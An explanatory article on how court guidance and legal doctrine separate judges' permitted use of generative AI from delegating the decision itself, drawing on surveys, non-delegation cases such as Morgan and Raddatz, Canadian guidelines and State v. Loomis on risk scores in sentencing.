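# Where Court Guidance Draws the Line Between AI Assistance and Judicial Decision

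## Courts, generative AI and the guidance given to judges

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or other content in response to an instruction. Since late 2023, courts and judicial councils in many countries have issued guidance documents on it. The term covers any policy, guideline, rule or position statement that tells judges how they may use AI, whatever its legal force. Most of the courts and councils accept AI as an aid but reserve the decision to the judge. They disagree about which tasks count as assistance and which are part of deciding.

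### How a judgment is made

A judgment is the document in which a court decides a dispute and explains its decision. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. The judgment usually opens with the procedural history, which covers who sued whom, when, and what the court has ruled so far. It then sets out the submissions, which are each side's arguments. In the findings of fact, the judge settles what happened where the parties disagree, such as whether the builder left out a waterproof layer or a storm tore it off, and may have to decide which witnesses to believe. The judge also states the law that governs the claim, such as the standard of workmanship the contract required. The reasons explain why the judge found those facts and how the law applies to them. The judgment ends with the order, which either requires the builder to pay a stated sum or dismisses the claim. Courts vary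 this sequence, and a short judgment may combine several of these parts in one paragraph.

In a judgment, the procedural history and the submissions report what other people have done and argued. The rest is mostly the judicial function: finding the facts, interpreting and applying the law, exercising discretion (choosing among outcomes the law allows, such as the length of a prison sentence) and deciding the outcome. The judge does this on the record, meaning the evidence and submissions properly before the court, which the parties have been able to answer.

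Judges seldom do all of this work alone. In the United States, law clerks, often recent law graduates, research the law and prepare drafts, and student interns sometimes do the same. AI output can therefore enter a judgment through someone other than the judge. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's use of generative AI for a flawed opinion. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff as well as judges.

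### Generative AI and hallucination

A generative AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Its answer is a probable sequence of words, which may or may not be true. A hallucination is false output that an AI system presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also counts invented quotations and legislation, wrong accounts of what the law is or how it might apply, and factual errors as hallucinations. An invented case is the easiest of these to catch, since a search of a law report database will not find it. A real case cited for something it did not decide takes longer to detect, because somebody has to read it.

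Legal publishers sell research tools that draw their answers from databases of real cases and other legal documents, which makes fabrication less likely. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools did better than general-purpose chatbots but still made mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries. The tested products are now two years old, so these figures are weak evidence of current error rates, but they explain why so many guidance documents from the period urge caution about using AI for legal research.

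### What force the documents have

Guidance documents differ in who must follow them and in the consequences of breaking them. A statute has the widest reach. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk AI systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and the resulting duties fall mainly on the systems' suppliers.

Court rules bind the courts within a system. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian survey of foreign guidance, lists rules from Brazil's National Council of Justice and from California. California's rule 10.430 requires every court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must cover court staff's use for any purpose, but judges' use only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. Judges' use in adjudication falls under standard 10.80, which has similar contents but,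 like California's other standards of judicial administration, is a recommendation rather than a binding rule.

An internal policy is an instruction from a court system to the people who work in it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission describes one in Delaware that applies to judges, employees and volunteers, and one in South Carolina that restricts everyone to approved tools. A single judge can also set a policy for their own chambers (the judge's office and staff), as Neals did after the flawed opinion. Such policies are easier to enforce against staff, whom a court can discipline, than against judges, whose independence makes discipline more delicate. For example, the Superior Court of Quebec adopted a governance framework for its judges' use of AI in 2025 that has no formal disciplinary mechanism.

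In an ethics opinion, an advisory body explains how the existing code of judicial conduct applies to a new situation. The opinion creates no new duty, but a judge who ignores it may find it hard to answer a complaint. The duty it applies can be general. For example, the British Columbia Court of Appeal points to an ethical framework that requires judges to stay proficient in technology relevant to their work.

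Many of the best-known documents, including those of England and Wales, New Zealand and the Canadian Judicial Council, are non-binding guidelines. They carry weight because senior judges endorse them. Parts of a non-binding guideline may still be mandatory, because it may repeat an obligation that already binds the judge, such as deciding the case personally.

### From December 2023 to late 2026

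The judiciary of England and Wales published its first guidance on 12 December 2023, according to Inner Temple Library's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The New Zealand courts' guidelines for lawyers and lay litigants are dated five days earlier, and the courts also issued a companion text for judges. The Canadian Judicial Council followed in September 2024, and a society of South Korean judges and court researchers in February 2025.

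The English judiciary replaced its AI guidance in April 2025 and again that autumn. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) dates the current version to 31 October. This third version has a longer glossary and more on hallucination, bias in training data and confidentiality, according to the announcement, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance to its judges and staff on 31 July 2025.

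In September 2026 four levels of court in Quebec, from the Court of Appeal down to the municipal courts, published joint guidelines for judges. On 9 October the English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement is for the senior judges who work with the court service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, and it covers training, pilots, governance and transparency. Individual judges still have to consult the 2025 guidance about particular tasks. On 24 November the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to recommend safeguards, training and oversight for AI in the state's courts.

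### How much judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, with bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges represented in proportion to their numbers. The survey ran from the start of December 2025 to 19 December, and 112 judges replied. The questionnaire named twelve AI products and asked how often the judge used each at work.

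| Most frequent use of any listed tool | Share of the 112 judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

About six in ten judges had tried AI in their judicial work, and fewer than one in four used it regularly. They favored products made for lawyers over general chatbots. The most common use was legal research; 30 percent of judges reported using AI for it themselves, and 39.8 percent reported that others in their chambers did. Document review was a distant second. The English judiciary advises against using AI for legal research, at least where the judge cannot verify the results independently.

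With 112 replies, chance alone could shift a figure like the 38.4 percent by about nine points in either direction. Non-response is the larger worry. Sixty-nine judges reported some use, and if none of the 390 who did not reply had ever used AI, the share of users in the sample would be 14 percent. That extreme is unlikely, but Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that interest in AI, or discomfort about admitting to using it, may have influenced who answered. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw any conclusion about appeals courts. The survey is also a year old.

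NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* describes 13 one-hour interviews that researchers held with state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025 (NCSC is the National Center for State Courts, a US organization that supports court administration). All 13 judges used generative AI, but the researchers had picked early adopters, so this doesn't show how common its use is among judges generally. Even these enthusiasts agreed that the judge must determine the outcome. Several compared the software to a judicial intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. NCSC's partner in the project was the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI research tools to courts and lawyers, which is a reason for caution about the list of benefits.

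For the *Canadian Lawyer survey*, the journalist Mach (2026) sent Canada's courts more than a dozen questions, starting in mid-April 2026, and 21 of 51 replied. Because the questions went to institutions, the answers describe rules better than habits. Eleven courts follow the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines. Only three had rules on what law clerks may do with generative AI, even though clerks do a lot of drafting and research.

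The same survey contains one of the few accounts of judges using AI under controlled conditions. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteers from the Superior Court of Quebec, about 11 percent of its bench, worked with Microsoft tools that the court had cut off from the web and linked to legal codes and an internal family law manual. They could not use the tools to draft rulings. Of those who reported back, 89 percent used the tools to revise text, and smaller majorities used them for translation, drafting help and legal research. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions, a low count that includes only the errors somebody noticed and recorded. At the Quebec Court of Appeal, several judges tested commercial legal AI software over a few weeks in spring 2026, and the concerns they raised led the court to bar judges and staff from using it at the time. The two courts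 tried different products under different controls, so their results do not contradict each other.

### Federal policy in the United States

In the American survey, about a third of the judges permitted or encouraged the use of AI in their chambers, 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without prohibiting it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Close to half said that court administrators had offered them no training.

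This patchwork follows from the federal judiciary's approach to AI guidance. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, described that approach in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley of 21 October 2025. Earlier that year, its director had set up a task force of judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff to identify the issues and recommend policies. The task force wrote the interim guidance of July 2025, which the office describes as general, non-technical suggestions and as temporary guideposts until something more permanent is ready. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI and encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which its people may use approved tools.

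Much therefore depends on the individual court. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Law360 for *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that "there are no standards right now." Interim guidance does exist, but his complaint was that 94 federal districts, each with its own technology department, were separately working out how to handle AI. State courts vary just as much. New Jersey's judiciary built a secure internal tool that went from 11 pilot users in early 2025 to more than 2,000, while judges in Cook County, Illinois, had not yet received clearance to use AI.

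By September 2026 the federal position had changed only a little. Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the task force, described its progress after a meeting of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Reuters reported his remarks, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) relayed them. The 24-member task force had identified more than 60 issues, from information security to probation, and had prepared 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. No permanent policy had yet replaced the guidance. The judiciary had never published the guidance, so outsiders know it mainly through the letter to Grassley. Thomas expected further recommendations within the following year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference.

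Some federal appeals courts use AI for clerical tasks. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals the previous year, uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check whether filings meet local formatting and procedural requirements. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit said the software flags defects so that the clerk's office can ask for a corrected document, but does not decide whether to reject an appeal.

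## Why a judge may not hand over the decision

The US federal courts' interim guidance and the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines both warn judges against delegation, which means letting someone or something else perform part of the judicial function in the judge's place. The legal argument against it runs as follows:

1. The law gives the power to decide a case to a particular person, the judge.
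2. The judge may not transfer that power.
3. Some uses of AI transfer it.
4. Those uses are therefore unlawful.

If this argument is sound, it applies equally to software that never makes a mistake. It doesn't depend on AI being bad at law or on judging being inherently human. But it leaves open the harder question of which uses of AI transfer the power to decide.

### Where the law puts the power

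Article III of the US Constitution gives the judicial power to the Supreme Court and the lower courts that Congress creates. Article III judges hold office for life unless Congress removes them for misconduct, and Congress cannot cut their pay. These protections shield judges from political pressure, but they do little good if someone without them makes the decision. In *Campbell v. United States District Court for Northern District California* (1974), a petitioner argued that under Article III only a judge with those protections could hear a motion to suppress evidence (a request to keep it out of the trial). The appeals court held that the judge was allowed, but not required, to call witnesses who had already testified before a magistrate, a more junior judicial officer.

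In European and Canadian law, the argument rests on the litigant's rights. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. Section 11(d) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives anyone charged with an offence a similar right. Neither provision mentions delegation, but one can infer that litigants do not get what it guarantees if someone outside the tribunal decides their case.

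These texts name courts and tribunals, though, and a court has staff. The texts are therefore consistent with the argument that a judgment is lawful as long as it comes from the right institution, whoever there worked it out. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a case about livestock.

### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. The agencies filed fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew only what department employees had told him in private. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the order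 would be invalid if these allegations were true.

Hughes reasoned that the power belonged to the Secretary, not to the department as a body in which one official could examine the evidence and another make the findings. Courts treated such findings as conclusive only because they assumed that the official had weighed the evidence, and an official who has not considered the evidence cannot have weighed it. Hughes called this duty "akin to that of a judge" and wrote, in a sentence that later courts repeated, "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyze it, but the Secretary still had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified the order.

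*Morgan* has limits as authority on judges and AI. It concerned the head of a government department and rested on a statute that required a "full hearing," so the Court did not need to decide what the Constitution demanded. But Hughes took the duty he applied to the Secretary from the tradition of judicial proceedings, and it would be odd if judges themselves had a weaker duty.

The defect in *Morgan* was that the Assistant Secretary heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order, while the Secretary took responsibility for it without having heard anything. Strictly speaking, this is not a case about delegation. If the Assistant Secretary had also found the facts and made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could assign him that job, and the Court left that question open.

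Under *Morgan*, a judge who signs a chatbot's analysis unread cannot defend the order by saying that no power has changed hands, because the complaint in that case was that the person who signed had not considered the matter. The defense is fair on a formal view of delegation, since the order bears the judge's signature and takes effect by the judge's authority.

Such a complaint is hard to prove. The government's lawyers warned in 1936 that tribunals would be paralyzed if a losing party could make officials testify about how carefully they had deliberated. The agencies later failed to prove in the district court that they had been denied a full hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void in 1938 because of procedural defects. In 1941, in its fourth decision in the litigation, the Court said that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes. A litigant who suspects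 that a judge let a chatbot decide would probably need some outward sign, such as an invented case in the judgment.

### Which work a judge may pass on

Judicial discipline cases provide direct authority against a judge handing over the power to decide. The National Center for State Courts (2016) collected such cases from across the United States. California's Supreme Court censured a judge who conferred with his bailiff at the bench and then imposed the sentences the bailiff proposed. When the bailiff suggested being less obvious about it, the judge began calling him over on the pretext of giving him an errand. A Wisconsin judge was reprimanded for having a law professor prepare her opinions on dispositive motions (those that can end a case) in 32 cases.

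New York's advisory committee on judicial ethics says a judge may delegate ministerial functions but not judicial ones. Someone else may count the cash a defendant posts as bail, but the judge must decide whether a bond is adequate. A law clerk may hold a conference with the parties and give them an opinion of the case if the clerk makes clear that the judge will decide independently.

In 2015 a supervising judge asked the committee whether court clerks could apply a fixed schedule of fines to motorists who pleaded guilty in writing. The clerks could not have departed from the schedule, and any motorist could have chosen to see a judge instead. The committee still said no, because a judge must set each fine on the facts of the case and a binding schedule, in its view, amounts to deciding in advance. This is about as close as the older authorities come to automated judging. The committee's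 objection cannot have been that the clerks might exercise poor judgment, since the judges would have written the schedule and the clerks would only have applied it.

The committee later added that a judge may ethically let clerks in a traffic violations bureau accept pleas and set fines if the law permits it. The ban on transferring judicial power therefore does not apply where the law authorizes the transfer, at least as a matter of ethics. Iuliano (2023) observes in *The Judicial Nondelegation Doctrine* that American courts delegate judicial power to other branches of government thousands of times a day, despite a doctrine that forbids it.

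Judges may thus transfer some of their power in some circumstances. The New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which disciplines the state's judges, objects to "undue or unauthorized reliance upon non-judges," which describes the limit better than a flat prohibition does. Reliance may be unauthorized because the helper has no proper role in the case, however good the work, or undue because the judge leaves too much to a helper who does have a proper role. A court that approves an AI tool for its judges authorizes some reliance on it, but a judge can still rely on it too much.

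### Magistrate judges and special masters

Federal magistrate judges show how far authorized help can go. District judges appoint and can remove them, and magistrates do not have life tenure. The magistrate decides many smaller pretrial matters, and the district judge may reconsider an order that is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. On dispositive motions, which under the statute include motions to suppress evidence in criminal cases, the magistrate can only hold a hearing and send the judge proposed findings and a recommendation. The parties receive a copy, and the judge must decide *de novo*, or afresh, any points to which they object.

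In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of this work the judge had to do in person. Prosecutors had charged Raddatz with unlawfully receiving a firearm. Raddatz said he had made incriminating statements because federal agents promised him the charge would be dismissed, and the agents denied it. A magistrate heard both sides and believed the agents. The district judge read the transcript, listened to the lawyers' arguments and accepted the magistrate's recommendation without hearing any witnesses. The court later convicted Raddatz and sentenced him to six months in prison.

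The Supreme Court upheld the procedure by five votes to four. Congress had required the judge to decide the matter afresh, but not to rehear the evidence. The judge could give the magistrate's findings whatever weight they merited, as long as the judge made the final decision, and could also reject the findings or recall the witnesses. The majority thought less was at stake in a suppression hearing than in the trial, so the ruling may not extend to findings of guilt.

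Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, argued that when a dispute is entirely about whom to believe, a judge with only a transcript must either accept the magistrate's view blindly or flip a coin. The majority gave this point some support in a footnote. It assumed that a judge would be unlikely to reject a magistrate's decisive findings on credibility without hearing the witness, and said that doing so could raise "serious questions." A judge could therefore accept the recommendation easily but might have to hold another hearing to reject it. This weakens a safeguard that consists mainly of the judge's freedom to reject the recommendation. The same imbalance arises whenever a judge can adopt an AI summary of the evidence in a minute but would need a day to check it.

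Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined the majority, saw the judge as a backup who gave the defendant a second chance before a neutral decision-maker. He also relied on the fact that the law set standards for magistrates' competence and impartiality and that judges kept complete supervisory control. A judge who asks a chatbot to assess a witness and then reviews its answer provides only the backup, because no neutral officer has seen and heard the witness beforehand.

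Another difference is that the parties have a right to object to a magistrate's report. Five years after *Raddatz*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Arn* that the statute does not require the judge to review a report when nobody objects to it. The system therefore depends heavily on the parties to find mistakes, which they can do because they have the report. They do not ordinarily receive the answers a chatbot gives a judge.

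Special masters work in a similar way. A court appoints a special master, often a practicing lawyer, to take evidence and report on it. The Supreme Court uses them in cases that begin there, such as lawsuits between states. The master finds the facts and states conclusions of law, and the parties file objections, called exceptions, to the report. The Court noted in *Raddatz* that a master's recommendations are only advisory, although it regularly acts on them.

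### Law clerks

A law clerk's memos and drafts do not go to the parties, and no statute like the Magistrates Act sets out how much of the clerk's work the judge must redo. According to SCOTUSblog, Chief Justice William Rehnquist defended giving work to clerks but thought each justice must keep control of the explanation as well as the outcome.

| Helper | What the judge receives | Can the parties object? | What the judge must keep |
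|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrate judge, on a dispositive motion | Proposed findings and a recommendation | Yes | A fresh determination of disputed points, the power to recall witnesses, and the final ruling |
| Special master | A report on the facts and the law | Yes | The final ruling |
| Law clerk | Research, memos and draft opinions | No | Control of the outcome and, on Rehnquist's view, of the reasons |

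Of the three, the clerk most resembles a chatbot, and judges' reliance on clerks raises the most serious objection to the argument. *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (Dorf on Law, 2018) recounts that Richard Posner, a retired federal appeals judge who wrote his own first drafts, believed only a handful of federal judges did the same. *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (Above the Law, 2016) defends leaving first drafts to clerks as the best way for most federal judges to work. If a judge may sign an opinion that a recent law graduate drafted, it is hard to see why the same judge may not read a software draft with the same care and sign it.

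Some judges may not read their clerks' drafts carefully. Lat's *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks* describes an investigation, made public in 2026, of a federal trial judge in Atlanta whose main misconduct was a separate matter. Six former clerks told the investigating committee that the judge rarely, if ever, made substantive edits to the civil orders they drafted, and several times told a clerk to file an order within minutes of receiving it. The judge replied that closely reviewing finished drafts was the most efficient way to handle a large caseload. The committee was "troubled" by the claim that the judge took no part in resolving civil cases, but found no misconduct in the supervision of clerks and accepted the judge's commitment to be more involved. If the clerks were right, the judge did roughly what the agencies accused the Secretary of doing in *Morgan*.

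It is unclear how common this is. One former clerk told Lat that in more than three years, across three clerkships, he could recall a judge overruling his recommendation on a motion only once. His judges may have deferred to him too readily, or most of the motions may have been easy. Another former clerk said that 90 percent of cases "decide themselves." Lat believes that the vast majority of federal judges supervise their clerks appropriately. Mitu Gulati, a law professor who has interviewed around 150 federal judges with two colleagues, pointed out that nobody can identify overdelegation without knowing the right amount of delegation, and said that the right amount was still not easy to work out after the interviews.

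People who would allow clerks but restrict AI can reply that judges supervise their clerks, and that clerks owe duties and must answer for their conduct.

Supervising a chatbot differs in degree from supervising a clerk, since a judge can read either one's draft closely or carelessly. But a clerk who feels out of their depth may say so, and a judge cannot count on software to do the same. Several of the Atlanta clerks said they had been uncomfortable with how much discretion they seemed to have.

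The reply about duties has more force, because here clerks and AI differ in kind. Clerks must follow a code of conduct for judicial employees, and the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court whose region includes Atlanta, tells them that confidentiality does not prevent them from reporting anyone's wrongful conduct. A court can also dismiss a clerk who makes up a citation. Software has no duties and cannot be dismissed. Its supplier may owe the court something under a contract, but that is very different from a personal obligation to the court in a particular case.

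Despite these differences between clerks and software, the rule against delegation is about what the judge does. A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread has not considered the case, even if a conscientious clerk makes the draft more likely to be correct. The clerk answers to the judge and the court, and the litigants may never learn who wrote the draft. When the question is only whether the judge has given the decision away, clerks and software therefore differ at most in degree.

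The differences in kind between a clerk and an AI model affect how risky their help is, and so does scale. A clerk's blind spots affect one judge's cases, often for only a year or two, while a model that hundreds of judges use could repeat the same mistake in all their courts. These are good reasons for tighter precautions with AI, but they do not excuse a judge who signs a clerk's work unread. A court that forbids judges to sign AI output unread should, to be consistent, forbid it with clerks' work too.

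### How the Canadian guidelines apply the rule to AI

At least on paper, the Canadian Judicial Council consistently applies the same rule to people and software. The Council oversees judicial conduct and is made up of the chief justices and associate chief justices of Canada's superior courts, according to a law firm's summary, Torys' *AI will not be judging you*. The Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) open with the New York commission's sentence about undue or unauthorized reliance on non-judges, which the commission had also used in a 2016 annual report criticizing letting court clerks set traffic fines. They then say that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities."

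The guidelines thus extend a rule about people to software. The words about capabilities rule out the argument that a sufficiently good system could be trusted with the decision. The Wisconsin case is a human parallel, since a law professor may well know more law than the judge, but the judge still has to make the decision.

Felsky and Eltis also list kinds of help that do not count as deciding. A judge may consult a law clerk on a legal question, have an assistant proofread and format a draft, use a spell-checker, or dictate to speech recognition software. The clerk contributes to the substance of the case, while the software only handles words. A chatbot that answers legal questions is software that contributes to the substance, and the list does not settle where it belongs. If the test is whether the judge still decides, the chatbot belongs with the clerk. Felsky and Eltis lean that way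 when they describe language models as powerful tools for research as well as for editing and translation. But they also warn that people may become unable to verify AI output as models develop, and a judge who cannot check an answer would struggle to claim that the decision was independent of it.

Their concern with judicial independence goes beyond delegation. Whoever selects the training data influences what an AI system produces, and a commercial developer or government purchaser may want something other than what the court needs. A judge who makes every decision personally could still be influenced by a tool that a government department, itself a frequent litigant, helped specify. Article 6 and section 11(d) address this concern more directly than the argument about transferred power does, because they guarantee a tribunal free of such influence. *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about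 risk scores in sentencing, raises the related problem of how much a tool may influence a judge who still makes the final decision.

The last step of the argument is that improper delegation is unlawful, which can have different consequences. In the American discipline cases the judge was sanctioned, while in *Morgan* the order itself was at risk. Felsky and Eltis cite *Haghshenas v. Canada*, a 2023 Federal Court ruling on an immigration decision made with input from AI. Justice Brown held that the outcome depended on whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether an official had used AI, and that any other approach would "elevate process over substance." *Haghshenas* concerned an official's decision, whereas Colombia's ruling T-323 of 2024 concerned a judge's use of a chatbot. Still, *Haghshenas* is hard to reconcile with *Morgan*. There, Hughes rejected the argument that it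 was enough for the evidence to support the findings, because the agencies were entitled to a decision from someone who had considered their case.

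## Informing a decision and determining it: State v. Loomis and later cases

A judge who reads everything, makes the decision and signs the order can still give a machine's output too much weight. The fullest judicial discussion of how much weight is too much is in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing appeal decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The case predates AI chatbots and concerned software that produces risk scores. The court held, roughly, that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it.

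### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent, which carried a combined maximum of 17 and a half years. The prosecution dropped a charge of recklessly endangering safety and two firearms charges on condition that they were "read in," which meant that the judge could still consider them when sentencing him within that maximum.

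The presentence report, which gives a judge background on the offender, came with an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe designed the tool to help corrections officials place offenders and plan their treatment. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to compare the person with a group of similar people. It then gives separate scores, from one to ten, for the risks of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The presentence report included a caution that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

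The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the trial judge, Scott Horne, first discussed Loomis's criminal record, work history, treatment needs and offense. He then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment tools. He also disbelieved Loomis's account of the shooting and treated the read-in charges as a serious aggravating factor. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

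Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A psychologist testified for him that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that a judge could not tell which state's population it was comparing the offender with. Judge Horne refused. He said that the score had only corroborated his own analysis and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same."

### The ruling and its warnings

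On appeal, Loomis argued that the court's use of the score had denied him due process in three ways. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The score described a group, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. COMPAS also took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's criminal history, including his 12 arrests, and that he could dispute any of them. He could not see how much each answer counted, however. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual. A young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent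 offense. But the court thought a judge who weighed the score alongside other evidence could allow for this. On gender, it found that a tool that ignored the difference between men and women would misclassify both, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender in sentencing him.

The court nevertheless restricted what judges may do with the scores. A judge may consider one when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. A judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which factors other than the score "independently support the sentence imposed."

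Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now set out these limits, along with five warnings:

- The tool's proprietary status has prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
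- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to revise the warnings as evidence accumulated. For example, they could drop or reword the fourth warning once researchers had completed a Wisconsin study.

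Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider a score alongside other factors but violates due process by relying on it, which she took to mean depending on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also criticized her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe when neither side's lawyers could explain how COMPAS worked.

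### What counts as determining a sentence

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because Horne had given other reasons for it and had said that the score made no difference. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The court also found that Horne had given the score "little or no weight." That finding is hard to reconcile with the sentencing transcript, in which Horne named the risk assessment tools among his reasons for ruling out probation.

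The opinion never defines "determinative," and it supports two readings. Under the first, a score determines the sentence if the judge would have imposed a different sentence without it. The court seemed to have this reading in mind when it accepted Horne's assurance. Under the second, a score determines the sentence only if the judge's other reasons would not support that sentence alone. This reading better fits the duty to give independent reasons. The two readings diverge whenever the evidence would justify more than one sentence, which is common.

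Suppose a judge has to choose between probation and two years in prison for a burglar with a high COMPAS score. The judge chooses prison and cites the burglar's record and the harm to the victims. Any of three things might have happened:

| How the judge got there | Would the sentence have been different without the score? | Do the other reasons support it? | What an appeal court would see |
|---|---|---|---|
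| The judge would have chosen prison anyway | No | Yes | The record and the harm |
| The case was close and the score tipped it | Yes | Yes | The record and the harm, unless the judge admits that the score was decisive |
| The judge began from the score and then found other reasons | Possibly, and the judge may not know | Yes | The record and the harm |

A judge who would have chosen prison without the risk score has complied with *Loomis* on either reading. But an appeal court has to rely on the judge's own account of this, and Horne gave his only after Loomis had challenged the sentence. A judge whose sentence is being challenged has an obvious motive to say that the score changed nothing, and may sincerely believe it.

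The rule is hardest to apply in close cases. If a score may never decide a close case, it can never change a sentence, and showing it to the judge has little point. The court clearly thought scores were useful, for instance for diverting low-risk offenders from prison, but a score can't help with that if it only confirms the judge's existing view. The rule must therefore let a score decide some cases, which favors the second reading. But on that reading the rule is weak, because in a close case the other reasons will support either sentence. Roggensack's distinction doesn't help much here, since the outcome of a close case depends on whichever factor decided it.

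A judge who began from the score may be honest in citing the defendant's record and the harm, since these are real reasons and the judge may believe they decided the sentence. Researchers can look for the score's influence by comparing judges who saw a score with judges who did not, but an appeal court reviewing one judge's sentence cannot make that comparison.

In practice, an appeal court can identify improper reliance on the score when the judge cites little else or says that the score decided the matter. Wisconsin law also requires the defendant to prove reliance on an improper factor by clear and convincing evidence. Unfortunately, a judge who is open about relying on the score is therefore more likely to be reversed than one who relies on it without saying so.

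The other reasons may also not be independent of the score. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history, which Horne cited separately, so when he said the score corroborated his analysis, he was partly counting the same arrests twice.

### Indiana, Canada and the European Union

The Indiana Supreme Court had considered risk scores six years before *Loomis*. Anthony Malenchik complained that a trial judge had referred at sentencing to his results on the LSI-R, an assessment that predicts reoffending, and the SASSI, which screens for substance dependence. The court's opinion, which the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Malenchik v. State* (2010) reproduces at length, mainly limits which decisions the scores may inform. Judges may use them to decide how an offender serves a sentence, such as whether to suspend part of it or which treatment program to order. A judge may not treat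 a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to set the sentence's total length.

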